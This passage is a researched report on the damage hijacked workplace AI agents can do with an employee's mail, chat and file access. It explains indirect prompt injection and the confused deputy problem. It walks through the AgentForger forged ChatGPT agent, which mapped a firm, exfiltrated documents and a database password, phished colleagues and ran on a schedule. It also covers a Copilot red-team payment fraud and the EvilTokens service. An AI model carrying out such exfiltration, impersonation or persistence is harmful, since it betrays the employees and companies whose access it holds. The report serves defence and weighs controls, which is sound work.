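# What a hijacked workplace AI agent can do with an employee's mail, chat and documents

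## How a workplace AI agent acts with an employee's access

A workplace AI agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step office tasks by calling tools, for example to search a mailbox, open a document or post in a chat channel. It uses connectors, which let it read from or act in services such as Outlook, Slack or Google Drive under permissions someone has granted. An agent needs company data to be of much use in an office, so companies usually let it work with the access of the employee it serves. Whoever takes control of the agent has that access too. The agent's blast radius is everything an attacker could read, change or cause this way before someone stops the attack.

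### One request, from the employee to the mailbox and back

Suppose an accounts clerk whose company uses Microsoft Outlook asks ChatGPT to "summarise this week's supplier emails". The connection has to be set up first. An administrator of the company's ChatGPT workspace enables the Outlook connector, and an administrator of Microsoft Entra, the company's sign-in system, approves any permissions that need organisation-wide consent. The clerk then signs in to Microsoft and agrees to the connection.

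She does so through OAuth, a standard that lets a person give one service access to another without handing over a password. Microsoft issues tokens, which the software presents instead of the password. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), the platform stores an encrypted, long-lived refresh token and uses it to obtain short-lived access tokens when a call needs one. Each access token carries scopes, which name the operations the clerk or her administrator has allowed, such as Mail.Read for reading her mail and Mail.Send for sending it.

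The request then runs as follows:

1. The model turns the clerk's sentence into a call to the connector's search action, with senders and a date range filled in.
2. OpenAI's platform attaches an access token to the call. It keeps the token out of the model's input, so a trick that makes the model print its input should not reveal it.
3. The call goes to Microsoft Graph, the interface through which outside software reaches Microsoft's mail, files and calendars. Microsoft checks the scopes and the clerk's own rights.
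4. The matching messages come back with their subjects, senders, recipients, times and text.
5. That text joins the clerk's request in the model's input, and the model writes the summary.

Software that acts for a signed-in person in this way has delegated access. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* explains that a call fails unless both the application and the person have the necessary rights. In its example, an employee called Alice opens a file through an app. If the file is in her own OneDrive and the app has the Files.Read scope, the call succeeds. If the file is in another user's drive, OneDrive refuses, whatever scope the app holds, because Alice has no right to it. The example leaves shared files aside. Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* describes the result as an intersection, so the agent can do only what both the user and the application may do. Microsoft's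 *Agent OAuth flows* describes agents on Microsoft's identity system that also act for signed-in users, with their consent.

This rule protects the clerk less well than her colleagues, because U includes her whole mailbox and any shared mailbox she can open. The token does not limit U to mail about suppliers or mail from this week, since those limits were only in the request she typed.

An agent's access can be wider than its task requires. Summarizing mail needs little beyond the Mail.Read permission, but OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* lists fourteen permissions for the mail connector, including permission to send and change mail, read shared mailboxes and look up basic profiles across the company directory. Administrators can trim the list before they approve it, but on Microsoft's confirmation screen they can only accept the whole selection or cancel. Granting a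 Microsoft permission does not enable the matching action in ChatGPT, which a workspace administrator has to do separately. The agent may therefore be able to do less than its token permits, but ChatGPT's settings would not restrict someone who stole the token.

### Reading, writing and whose account it is

Searching the mailbox is a read action, which retrieves information without changing anything. If the clerk had also asked the agent to reply to the suppliers, it would have needed a write action, which changes or sends something. Many products have an approval gate, a setting that makes the agent wait for a person's consent before it takes a write action.

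Whether an agent needs approval before it acts depends on its configuration. OpenAI's workspace agents are agents that a company's staff build in ChatGPT and share with one another. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the default for writes is "Always ask", but for some apps the builder can choose "Never ask" or set different rules for particular actions. The whitepaper states that ChatGPT requires user confirmation for external writes, which conflicts with the help page's account of workspace agents. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* (2026) agrees with the help page that approval is a default that builders can change, so anyone assessing an agent has to look up its actual setting. For reads, administrators can require confirmation or let the agent proceed without it.

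Agents can also run unattended. A builder can put a workspace agent on a schedule, start it from another program or have it answer every message in a Slack channel. The clerk's weekly summary would suit a schedule, but then nobody would be watching as the agent read the mail. Microsoft calls delegated access "usually a poor choice" for jobs that must run without a signed-in user. For those jobs, it offers app-only access, in which the software uses its own identity. This is not necessarily safer, because an application permission can give the software access to many users' data at once.

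A workspace agent can connect to an app in two ways. With an end-user account, each person who runs the agent signs in as themselves, so the agent's access depends on who is running it. With an agent-owned account, everyone who runs the agent uses one shared connection. Agents in Slack need an agent-owned account because Slack cannot pause a run while each user signs in. OpenAI advises builders to use a service account, which belongs to no individual, and to limit what it can open. If a builder connects a personal account instead, other people may read the builder's data and act in the builder's name.

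In *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026), a governance professional in healthcare worries that a colleague who is cleared to see patient records could build an agent and share it, giving everyone who uses the agent access to those records. This is a fear rather than a recorded breach, but it follows directly from how shared connections work.

### Four ways to gain the access

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a supplier's email, and the agent follows them. An attacker can also have a new agent, called a forged agent, created under the employee's account. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) demonstrated this against ChatGPT with a single link, before OpenAI fixed the vulnerability. Someone who has broken into the employee's account can open the assistant there and ask it for whatever they want.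 Someone who steals a connector's stored tokens can call the connected service directly, without going through the model.

Which defences still work depends on the kind of attack. An approval gate can help against injected instructions, because the real employee sees the request. On a stolen account, the intruder sees it instead and clicks "approve". With a forged agent, the attacker chooses the settings and may leave out the gate. With stolen tokens, the attacker bypasses both the model and its gates, so only the tokens' scopes and the employee's own rights limit the attacker's access.

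### Why hidden instructions work

Indirect prompt injection exploits the last step of the clerk's request, where the suppliers' words and her own enter the same input. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection, explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that language models follow instructions in content and cannot reliably distinguish them by source. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure "instruction boundary collapse".

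Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with queries that keep commands and data apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that the comparison misleads people because a language model has no such separation to enforce. It predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can train models to give some instructions priority, and OpenAI reports that this training has measurably raised resistance. David C accepts that such measures lower the risk, but expects that prompt injection may never be completely fixed.

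The underlying problem has an older name in computer security, the "confused deputy", from Norm Hardy's paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy told a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, which translated users' code, was allowed to write in its own directory to keep usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The user had no authority to write there, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the bills. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources and could not keep them separate.

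*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) applies the term to AI agents that hold valid credentials. The clerk's agent uses her authority to follow instructions in a stranger's email. Microsoft's checks all pass because the token is genuine, the scope is right and the clerk is entitled to read her own mail.

Hardy's remedy was the capability, a single object that both names a file and authorises its use. The compiler would then write debugging output only where the user could already write. David C sees no equally clean solution for language models, which he calls "inherently confusable". He recommends a rule, from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. An agent would then lose its privileged tools while reading mail from strangers. Strictly applied, the rule would also stop the agent from looking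 up an order to answer a supplier's question, and such tasks are a good part of what people want a mail agent for.

Willison's lethal trifecta is a quicker test. An agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. A mail connector that can both read and send has all three, since anyone can email the clerk. Removing the sending action may not be enough, because data can also leave when an image loads from a web address or the user clicks a link. Willison notes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the cases he had collected, usually by blocking the route the data took out. They cannot do the same for every combination of tools that customers assemble themselves.

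The trifecta is meant to test for data theft, not to cover every kind of harm. An agent that cannot send data outside the company could still delete files, or message a colleague in the clerk's name and ask for a payment.

### Blast radius as a set of things within reach

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines blast radius as whatever a single mistake or break-in can touch or cause before the next step needs a fresh authorization decision. It includes everything the agent can actually use, including credentials, network routes, delegated tokens and services that will act on its behalf. These count even if the agent's prompt tells it not to use them.

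*SoK*, a survey of trust and authorization in agents by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), gathers several ways of measuring blast radius. Some use a permission graph, which links each identity to the resources it may use, and define the blast radius as the set of resources an identity can reach. Other methods use network connections, data flows or the authority an agent perceives itself to have.

For an agent with an employee's access, it helps to split that set into three parts. The division is this report's own.

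- **Direct reach** is what the agent's own connectors allow. For the clerk's agent that could mean her mailbox, the shared mailboxes she can open, the staff directory and, if her company has enabled it, sending mail as her.
- **Reach through credentials** is the further systems that open with passwords, keys or tokens the agent finds. Shi and colleagues give a small example: an agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links.
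- **Reach through people** is what colleagues do because they trust a message from the employee's account. Business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to redirect a payment, depended on that trust long before AI agents existed.

The agent's direct reach closely matches the permission graph, and an administrator can work out most of it from settings. A password in an old email links the clerk's mailbox to another identity with its own resources, and the company's permission records may not show that link. Finding such links requires searching the mail and documents themselves. No permission system records colleagues' trust. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) offers the nearest parallel in research on agents: an agent's reach can depend on which other agents it can influence, and an agent with no access to sensitive data may still be able to approve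 someone else's access.

The three-part version is deliberately broader than the definition in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, which stops at the next authorization decision. If a finance manager reads a forged message and approves a transfer to a criminal, the narrower definition excludes the loss because the approval is a new authorization decision.

A stricter formal definition has a similar gap. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each resource r a score b(r) between 0 and 1 and each agent a ceiling m. If R is the set of resources within the agent's scope and c is the part of the budget already used, the maximal blast radius is

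R ∩ {r : b(r) ≤ m − c}.

An agent with a ceiling of 0.5 that has already used 0.3 cannot access a resource that scores 0.4. The paper proves that when one agent delegates to another, the second agent's radius always lies within the first's, so a compromised agent further down the chain stays within the limits set above it. The guarantee covers only resources inside the agent's scope, not what an attacker does elsewhere with a password the agent has read out, or what a colleague does after receiving a convincing email.

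### How bad and how likely

None of these definitions measures how likely an attack is to succeed. Shi and colleagues state explicitly that their risk score for an action measures only impact. They rate how confidential the data is, how hard the action is to undo and how far its effects spread, then take the highest of the three ratings. Sending an email gets the top rating for being hard to undo. Reading an email gets a low rating on that measure, but if the message were full of passwords, its confidentiality rating would still raise the overall score.

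David C makes the same distinction for designers. Training a model to resist hidden instructions makes a hijack less likely. The impact of a hijack is the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools. Two agents built on the same model might be hijacked by the same malicious email equally often. If one has only Mail.Read and the other has Mail.Send with approvals off, the second can also write to the finance manager in the clerk's name.

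## AgentForger: a planted ChatGPT agent that mapped, searched and impersonated

AgentForger is a vulnerability in OpenAI's Workspace Agents that Zenity Labs, the research team of the security company Zenity, made public in July 2026. Clicking a link could create a forged agent under the victim's ChatGPT account with its approval gates turned off. OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 8 June 2026, four days after Zenity Labs reported it. The researchers built such an agent and gave it a series of tasks to find out how far its access went.

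### Who was exposed

The attack worked only on someone who had signed in to ChatGPT, had access to Workspace Agents and had already authorised at least one connector, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*. The new agent reused the existing connection, so no new consent screen appeared to warn the employee. The accounts clerk who connected Outlook to get her weekly supplier summary would have met these conditions if her company used Workspace Agents.

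According to OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026), workspace agents launched on 22 April, so ordinary customers could have been at risk for about seven weeks at most. OpenAI left the product off by default for Enterprise workspaces at launch, so those companies were at risk only if an administrator had turned it on.

An employee needed only one connector to be a possible victim, but Zenity Labs got its results from an account connected to Outlook, a calendar, Slack, Teams, Google Drive and SharePoint. Many offices use either Slack or Teams, and either Google's or Microsoft's file storage, so a forged agent there would have had fewer places to search.

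Nobody has reported a real attack. Zenity writes on its product page that there is "no evidence it was exploited in the wild", and TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports the same. Neither explains who looked or which records they searched. A forged agent works through the employee's genuine connections, so someone quickly checking mail or file logs could easily miss it.

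### What the evidence is

Zenity has a commercial interest in making the attack look alarming, since it sells products that detect and stop rogue agents, and its product page matches them to AgentForger step by step. The vulnerability itself is not in much doubt, because OpenAI accepted the report within a day and changed its product. But OpenAI's acceptance concerns how the agent was created. The evidence for what the agent did afterwards is Zenity Labs' own account and screenshots. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes these in some detail but does not report that anyone repeated the tests.

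Zenity Labs does not say whether it used a real company's data or a test workspace stocked with invented files. Invented files seem more likely, because a security firm is unlikely to publish a customer's board papers. Zenity also does not report how many attempts each task took, how often tasks failed or whether the model refused any of them. Its press release mentions "a dozen proof-of-concept scenarios". The researchers numbered their tasks up to at least 13, but they describe only four in full and mention another four in a single sentence. The results show only that an agent with these permissions could do certain things at least once.

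### Which controls would still have worked

The attacker chose the agent's settings, so approval gates and other restrictions that OpenAI leaves to an agent's builder would not have helped. To stop a forged agent, a control must be one its builder cannot change, such as a workspace administrator's setting or the permissions on a SharePoint folder. A colleague who checks a suspicious message can also stop the harm.

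The broadest such control lets administrators decide who may build agents. An employee without that right should not have been able to create one by clicking a link. For employees who need to build agents, the company has to look at what each kind of task requires. Zenity Labs did not rerun its tasks with controls in place, so the effect of each control is inferred from how OpenAI and Microsoft describe their products.

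### The map of the organisation

The researchers first had the agent map the organisation. It went through Outlook, Slack, Teams, Google Drive, SharePoint and the calendar, then emailed the attacker a report. The report listed people and their roles, Slack channels with their internal identifiers, active projects, relevant documents, recent discussions and recurring meetings. It also grouped the company's work into areas such as finance automation, the IT helpdesk, acquisition planning and board meeting preparation.

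One workstream was the rollout of endpoint detection and response, software that watches staff computers for signs of a break-in. An attacker who learns of the rollout knows that some computers may not have the software yet, and has a plausible reason to message staff about installing something. Attackers normally have to build up this sort of knowledge slowly, Zenity Labs points out, but here the agent returned it after one instruction.

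The agent needed only read actions to compile the map. OpenAI's Outlook mail connector can look people up in the company directory, and its calendar connector returns each meeting's title, time, location, description and attendees. For Teams, OpenAI's *Microsoft Teams app and setup in ChatGPT* lists separate permissions for reading chats, reading channel messages and listing teams and channels. One of them, ChannelMessage.Read.All, covers only channels the signed-in employee may already read, despite its name. OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT* describes the same limit for Slack.

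Removing any one of these connectors would have left gaps in the map but not prevented it. Blocking the report on its way out would have been more effective. The agent sent it by email, which is a write action, and OpenAI lets administrators limit the values that an action accepts across the whole workspace. Allowing agents to email only the company's own addresses would probably have kept the map inside the company. The agent might still have been able to send it another way, since Zenity Labs also tested a calendar invitation with an attendee controlled by the attacker, and an invitation can carry text to everyone on it.

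In a large company, the map would probably be less complete. OpenAI warns that a broad mail search may return partial results or an error, and that heavy use can exhaust an employee's Slack quota. An attacker who can give the agent several tasks could avoid some of these limits by asking it to map one department at a time.

### Documents in mail, Drive and SharePoint

In another task, the agent searched Google Drive, SharePoint and Outlook for anything important. A single run found:

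- a term sheet for a merger or acquisition;
- a board presentation that disclosed a revenue shortfall and planned job cuts;
- an export of employee records for the whole company, with contact details and pay.

Other searches turned up agreements, invoices and financial records, and one screenshot shows the agent emailing vendors' payment details to the attacker. The attacker did not have to name a file or know that it existed, because the model selected the important ones. If the researchers planted the files, though, finding them was easier than it would be in a shared drive with ten years of drafts and duplicates.

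The agent needed permission to read mail and files. According to guidance on Microsoft's Learn site, companies that want to keep an app out of SharePoint should grant it Files.Read but not the wider Sites.Read.All.

The employee's own access rights still limit what the agent can reach. Chico State's *Connect Microsoft 365 Apps (Outlook, Teams, SharePoint) to ChatGPT* assures users that ChatGPT "can only access data you can see". How much this limit protects a company depends on how carefully it shares its files. If someone once shared the folder containing the pay export with all staff, every employee's agent can read the export too.

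Restricting the pay export to a few people in human resources would therefore have kept it from a forged agent under almost anyone else's account. Zenity Labs does not give the victim's job, so it is unclear whether the company had shared these files too widely or the victim needed them for work. If the victim needed them, tighter sharing would not have helped, and the company would have had to disconnect file storage from that person's agents or stop the agents from sending data out.

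### Why combining sources matters

Zenity Labs argues that the danger comes from "aggregation" rather than from any single connector. Microsoft checks that the clerk may read her calendar, and Slack checks that she may read her channels, but neither service can determine what the information reveals once the agent combines it.

Suppose an attacker wants the clerk's company to pay a false invoice. Her mail contains earlier invoices and replies showing who approved them and for how much. Her calendar shows when the finance team meets to release payments and when the finance director is travelling. Her chats show whom she asks when something is urgent, how formally they write to each other, and whose requests people carry out without question. The directory lists job titles and addresses.

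By combining all the sources, the attacker can work out whom to write to, in whose name, on which day and about which supplier. The invoices alone would identify the suppliers and perhaps the approver, but not when the approver was busy or whose requests they would trust. The calendar would show that the director was away on Thursday, but not why that was useful. The acquisition papers from the document search would also give the attacker an excuse for secrecy, since people working on a confidential deal expect to be told not to discuss it.

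Zenity Labs reports that the map showed which users appeared central and that the agent found administrators and "high-value targets". It does not report that the agent identified the person who approves payments, although that information would usually be in the sources the agent searched.

Combining data from different sources also makes a blast radius harder to score. Under the scoring in *Bounded Agents*, a company might reasonably give a calendar a low score. The running budget helps a little, but it adds up separate scores, so the total doesn't reflect that a calendar becomes more sensitive when the same person also has the invoices.

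### A database password in Slack

The agent also searched Slack for messages containing passwords, put the results in a table and emailed them to the attacker. According to The Decoder, the screenshot shows a username and password for a database.

This task needed only the Slack connector and permission to read. That permission covers direct messages as well as channels, including passwords that colleagues sent each other privately. Blocking searches for the word "password" would not be a reliable defence. OpenAI says such constraints limit what an agent may ask an app to do but do not filter what the app returns, so a permitted search could still return a message containing a password. In Slack workspaces with AI search, ChatGPT can also search by meaning, without using the exact word.

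The surest control is to keep working passwords out of Slack. ChatGPT cannot retrieve a deleted message, and a password is useless once the company has changed it. This also protects against anyone who gets into the employee's Slack account without an agent.

The password gave the attacker a potential way into a database that the agent could not reach directly. Zenity Labs calls it a "pivot point" but does not report logging in, so it is unknown whether the password still worked, whether the database accepted connections from outside the company and what it contained. Zenity Labs also says in its summary that the agent found login codes, but it gives details only of the password.

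The researchers presented the search to the agent as legitimate security work. Zenity Labs does not explain why. The model may have refused a plainer request, or the researchers may only have expected it to.

OpenAI says in its launch post that safeguards keep agents "aligned with your instructions" when they meet misleading outside content, such as prompt injection. In a forged agent, the attacker has written those instructions, so the tasks the attacker later sends are consistent with them. A safeguard that looks for a conflict between the owner's wishes and an outsider's message may therefore find none. The model could still refuse a plainly harmful task, but that is a different safeguard, and Zenity Labs gives no figures on how well it worked.

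### Messages in the victim's name

The agent used the victim's Teams account to send several colleagues a group message about a new single sign-on system (one login for many services). The message, which appeared to come from their coworker, asked them to confirm their login details and linked to a fake Microsoft page built to capture those details. Zenity Labs does not show anyone entering a password, so the test establishes that the agent could deliver the message but not that colleagues would believe it.

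The agent needed a write permission to send this message. Microsoft Teams has separate permissions for reading and sending. Chat.Read lets an app read the employee's chats, ChatMessage.Send lets it post in them, and ChannelMessage.Send lets it post in channels. A company can let its agents summarise conversations without letting them post. If an administrator had disabled the sending actions in ChatGPT's Teams connector, the agent could not have sent the message, whatever approval settings the attacker chose. Employees could still ask ChatGPT for a draft and post it themselves.

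The researchers also tested phishing through Slack, which needs a similar permission to post. Creating the calendar invitation with the attacker-controlled attendee needed permission to change the employee's calendar. An administrator would have to disable the write actions in each connector separately, because turning off messages in Teams does not affect Slack or Outlook.

Messages like these could also spread the attack. Zenity writes in its press release that internal phishing "created additional compromised agents", but Zenity Labs' account of the tasks describes the fake login page but no second agent. If a colleague clicked a link that created another forged agent, that agent would have the colleague's access. An attacker who started with a junior employee could then reach a more senior colleague's files.

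### The request to wire $242,500

Zenity Labs tested a business email compromise message and a request to approve a wire transfer of $242,500. It does not name the connector, the recipient or the supposed reason for the payment. It writes in one place that it tested the request and in another that the agent "prepares a wire fraud lure", so it is unclear whether the message was sent. It does not report that any colleague replied, approved the transfer or paid.

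To send such a request, the agent would need a write permission, such as Mail.Send in Outlook or ChatMessage.Send in Teams, so disabling those actions would stop it. For a payment, however, the most important control is that the approver verifies the request, for example by calling the requester on a number already on file. This works even if the company has overlooked a connector. Replying to the message to ask whether it is genuine does not work, because an agent with access to the victim's mailbox or chat may be able to read the question and answer it.

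### From one click to lasting access

After a single click by the victim, the agent ran every five minutes, whether or not the victim had ChatGPT open. On each run, it could pick up a new instruction from the attacker, carry it out through the connected apps and return the result.

AgentForger resembles an older web attack, cross-site request forgery, in which a link makes the victim's browser carry out an unintended action on a site where they are already signed in. The harm from that attack is normally limited to the one action. The main difference is that AgentForger's unintended action was to create an agent that could go on to take many others. Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, calls the result "a forged insider".

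A schedule lets the attacker use the results of one run to plan the next. They can read the map first, choose which documents to look for and then write a message that suits the people involved. With only one run, they would have to guess in advance what the victim's accounts contain. A scheduled agent can also read new invoices and password-reset links as they arrive, which a one-off theft would miss.

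Repeated runs also make an unreliable agent more useful. If a task succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A task that works one time in ten would have about an 88% chance of working at least once in 20 attempts, which take 100 minutes at one run every five minutes. These figures are an illustration, not Zenity Labs' results, and real attempts would not be fully independent. A model that refuses a request once may well refuse it every time, and a missing permission will block all 20 attempts. Still, because a scheduled agent can keep retrying, the unreported failure rate matters less for it than for a single hijacked conversation.

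Access of this kind lasts until someone notices the agent and removes it. By April 2026, OpenAI's compliance logs already recorded the creation of agents, changes to their schedules and their calls to connectors, so Bargury's claim that "existing security controls were never built to see it" is too strong for a company that reads those logs. OpenAI says 99% of events reach the log within 30 minutes, but the forged agent could run about six times in that period. Scheduled runs also use paid credits, so an agent that never stops might show up in the company's spending.

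OpenAI's fix removed the feature of ChatGPT links that had let an outsider start the building process. That prevents attackers from forging new agents this way, but existing agents can run without the link. Neither Zenity nor the press reported whether OpenAI searched for agents that attackers might have created before 8 June. A company that used Workspace Agents during those seven weeks can check by asking each agent's listed owner whether they meant to build it.

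## Barracuda's Copilot test: from one mailbox to a redirected payment

An intruder who has taken over an employee's account can use the AI assistant already in it instead of forging an agent. Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat*, published in August 2026, describes a controlled test of what such an intruder could do. The company's red team, staff who play the attacker, started inside one employee's mailbox and used Microsoft's Copilot assistant there. The test ended with a finance team sending a simulated payment of $247,500 to the attackers' account.

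The attacker was signed in as the employee, so Copilot answered the attacker's requests and no hidden instructions were needed to trick it. Asking the user to approve Copilot's actions would not have helped, because the attacker would have been the one approving them.

### From the employee to the chief executive to finance

The red team first had Copilot create a mailbox rule that helped them keep their access. They then used Copilot to learn how the company was organised and which conversations were under way, including an email thread between the employee and the chief executive. Copilot drew on that thread to draft a message to the chief executive in the employee's writing style, and the team added a link presented as an invoice.

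The link led to an adversary-in-the-middle page, a fake login page that passes the victim's details to the real login service and copies the session token the service issues after a successful login. The token let the team into the chief executive's account despite multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity.

In Barracuda's account, the team asked Copilot about recent financial emails. Within seconds it listed invoices, amounts and transfers in progress, including a $247,500 contract payment awaiting final approval. Copilot then drafted a message to the finance team in the chief executive's style. The message named the payment and asked for an urgent change to the recipient's bank details. Barracuda says the finance team made the change and paid, while the attackers could answer any questions sent to the chief executive.

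Barracuda calls the exercise a "simulation", as does ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations* (2026), a summary by Thailand's computer emergency team. Barracuda does not say who played the chief executive and the finance team, or whether they knew about the test. The mailbox contents were probably invented, since the payment is for Lackawanna County, where the American sitcom *The Office* is set, and the attackers' email address includes the name of a fictional company from the show.

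The test is evidence that Copilot will find a pending payment and draft these messages when asked, but it provides almost no evidence of how often a real chief executive would click or a real finance team would pay. Barracuda sells email security, and its article recommends its own products as the defence.

### What Copilot contributed

Copilot searched, summarised, drafted messages and created mailbox rules. The stolen accounts and the fake login page provided the access.

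| Stage | What Copilot did | What else the attack needed | How a person could do Copilot's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping access | Created mailbox rules | The stolen accounts | Create the rules in the mailbox settings |
| Finding the executives | Summarised roles and current conversations | The employee's stolen account | Read the mail and the organisation chart |
| Writing to the chief executive | Drafted a message in the employee's style | The employee's real address and an existing thread | Copy the phrasing of earlier messages |
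| Taking over the chief executive's account | Nothing, beyond the message that carried the link | The fake login page, and a click | Not applicable |
| Finding a payment | Listed invoices and pending transfers | The chief executive's stolen session | Search the mailbox and read the results |
| Changing the bank details | Drafted the request in the chief executive's style | The chief executive's real address, and finance staff who complied | Write the request by hand |

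A person could carry out all of these steps without an assistant, and criminals already use the same methods. Microsoft describes a campaign against energy companies in which attackers stole sessions through fake login pages, changed mailbox rules and sent phishing messages from trusted internal accounts. The security company Darktrace describes an attacker who found a genuine invoice conversation with Siemens in a university's mail, copied the invoice's format and changed the bank details.

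### Bargury's demonstrations in 2024

Michael Bargury of Zenity, the company behind the AgentForger research, had already demonstrated much of this at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024. Zenity Labs' *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists demonstrations of what an attacker can do once in control of the victim's account. In one, a testing tool used Copilot to identify the victim's collaborators, find the latest exchange with each and draft a reply in the victim's style. The tool could prepare a tailored message for every collaborator, whereas Barracuda's team wrote to one executive.

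Other demonstrations required only an email from outside. *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes one in which the attacker's email presented the attacker's bank details as those of a trusted company. An employee who later asked Copilot for that company's bank details could receive the attacker's instead. The answer still cited genuine files, which made it look trustworthy, according to *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* (Schwartz, 2024). This technique, called indirect prompt injection, could redirect a payment without a stolen account or a forged request to the finance team.

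Neither Bargury nor Barracuda measured whether imitating someone's style makes a message more convincing. Barracuda expected its message to the chief executive to work because it drew on a real conversation and came from a trusted account, and both would be true of a message in a plainer style. A fraudster who writes the language well can also imitate a colleague without the assistant. The assistant probably helps most when the fraudster writes the language badly or wants to send many messages in several people's names. Recipients then lose a familiar warning sign, a message that doesn't sound like its sender.

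Barracuda's test added a complete sequence, from one employee's mailbox to a redirected payment, and suggests that Microsoft's safeguards do little against ordinary questions from a stolen account. Bargury told Schwartz in 2024 that he had found ten security mechanisms scanning Copilot's inputs, outputs and many steps in between. Such scanning can catch hidden instructions, but a request to summarise recent invoices looks the same whether it comes from a chief executive or from someone using the chief executive's session.

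Lazzaro described Bargury's attacks as proofs of concept, not as evidence that hackers were widely using Copilot this way. But by 2026, criminals were paying for a service that used AI to search stolen mailboxes for payments.

### Did the assistant add privileges?

Barracuda concludes that assistants are a risk mainly because they help attackers exploit privileges the attackers already have, not because they "create new privileges". Its test fits that conclusion, since everything Copilot returned came from accounts the red team had already entered. The only new rights the team gained were the chief executive's, which it got through the fake login page.

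Lazzaro, however, reports that Bargury worded requests so that Copilot relayed information the user had no permission to view, which would be a new privilege. Zenity Labs lists what may be the same demonstration, but describes it as bypassing data loss prevention and Microsoft's information protection. These controls govern how people handle sensitive content as well as who can open it, so it is unclear whether Copilot returned a file the account could not have opened. Microsoft said at the time that it was working with Bargury to address the vulnerabilities he had found. Barracuda's test did not depend on a flaw of this kind, and Barracuda reports no vulnerability for Microsoft to fix.

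An assistant can also make existing permissions more dangerous. Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) argues that Copilot applies permissions exactly as companies set them, but that most companies set them too broadly. For example, a board presentation may be three folders down in a SharePoint site that all staff can open. An intruder browsing the site might never find it, but Copilot could return it in answer to a general question. Varonis sells software that tightens permissions, but the argument doesn't depend on its product.

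The blast radius covers only what an attacker does before someone stops them, so speed can enlarge it even when permissions stay the same. OdieSec, a security practitioner's blog, describes an intruder who held an account at an accounting firm for just over two days in November 2025. In two days, an intruder who could read 1,000 messages a day would see a tenth of a 20,000-message mailbox, while an assistant could search all of it. The real difference would be smaller, since a competent intruder searches for useful messages instead of reading them in order.

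Varonis recommends narrower permissions and says that turning off Copilot would not solve the main problem. But narrower permissions would have helped little in Barracuda's test, because the employee needed access to the conversation with the chief executive, and the chief executive had to know about the payment.

### How much time an assistant saves

Barracuda did not measure how much faster Copilot made the attack. The phrase "within seconds" describes one search. The company gives no duration for the whole attack and reports no manual attack for comparison. In IDM's *Attackers Weaponise Copilot in Controlled Test*, Barracuda researcher Daniel Avulov says that assistants can improve the quality and speed of an attack, which is plausible but is his judgement, not a measurement.

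Better evidence comes from EvilTokens, a criminal service that launched in February 2026. *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026) reports that customers paid $1,500 to join and $500 a month. The service helped them break into email accounts, then used AI to summarise the mail, map people's roles, find conversations about payments and suggest whom to impersonate. It could also draft the messages. Microsoft linked it to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes at over 10,000 organisations. *Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the victims included real estate firms, banks and healthcare providers.

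Microsoft took the service offline in September, and British police arrested two alleged operators, who were later released on bail. The number of inboxes shows how widely criminals used the service, but not how many break-ins led to a payment.

Microsoft says that criminals used to spend days or weeks searching a stolen inbox for fraud opportunities, and that EvilTokens largely automated the work, cutting it to minutes. Abnormal AI, which sells email security, puts the change at "hours to seconds" in its paper *EvilTokens*. The two companies disagree about how long the manual work took. A skilled fraudster looking for one pending payment might need an hour, while someone working through years of mail in a foreign language might well need days.

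The assistant speeds up only the attacker's own work. Suppose searching and writing take three days by hand, and the chief executive and finance team take another two days to respond. If an assistant cuts the three days to ten minutes, the attacker's work is more than 400 times faster, but the whole attack is only about 2.5 times faster, taking about two days instead of five.

Saving labour matters more to someone attacking many companies. If reading each mailbox took two days, one person would need more than 65 years to read 12,000. EvilTokens' customers divided the work among themselves, and some may not have examined every account. Still, automation makes it worthwhile to search mailboxes that a fraudster would otherwise ignore.

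Criminals can get this benefit without the victim's assistant. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, cites findings that the EvilTokens service used Llama models to score a mailbox's financial exposure and GPT-4o-mini to translate its emails. The service then produced three tailored fraud scenarios for each mailbox. Removing Copilot would not prevent this. But an attacker using an outside model has to send it the mail, and Barracuda points out that using Copilot avoided bulk downloads that might have looked suspicious. An attacker who has stolen only the mailbox owner's session can also use Copilot to search documents and chats, without setting up other software.

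### Why a real payment is more convincing

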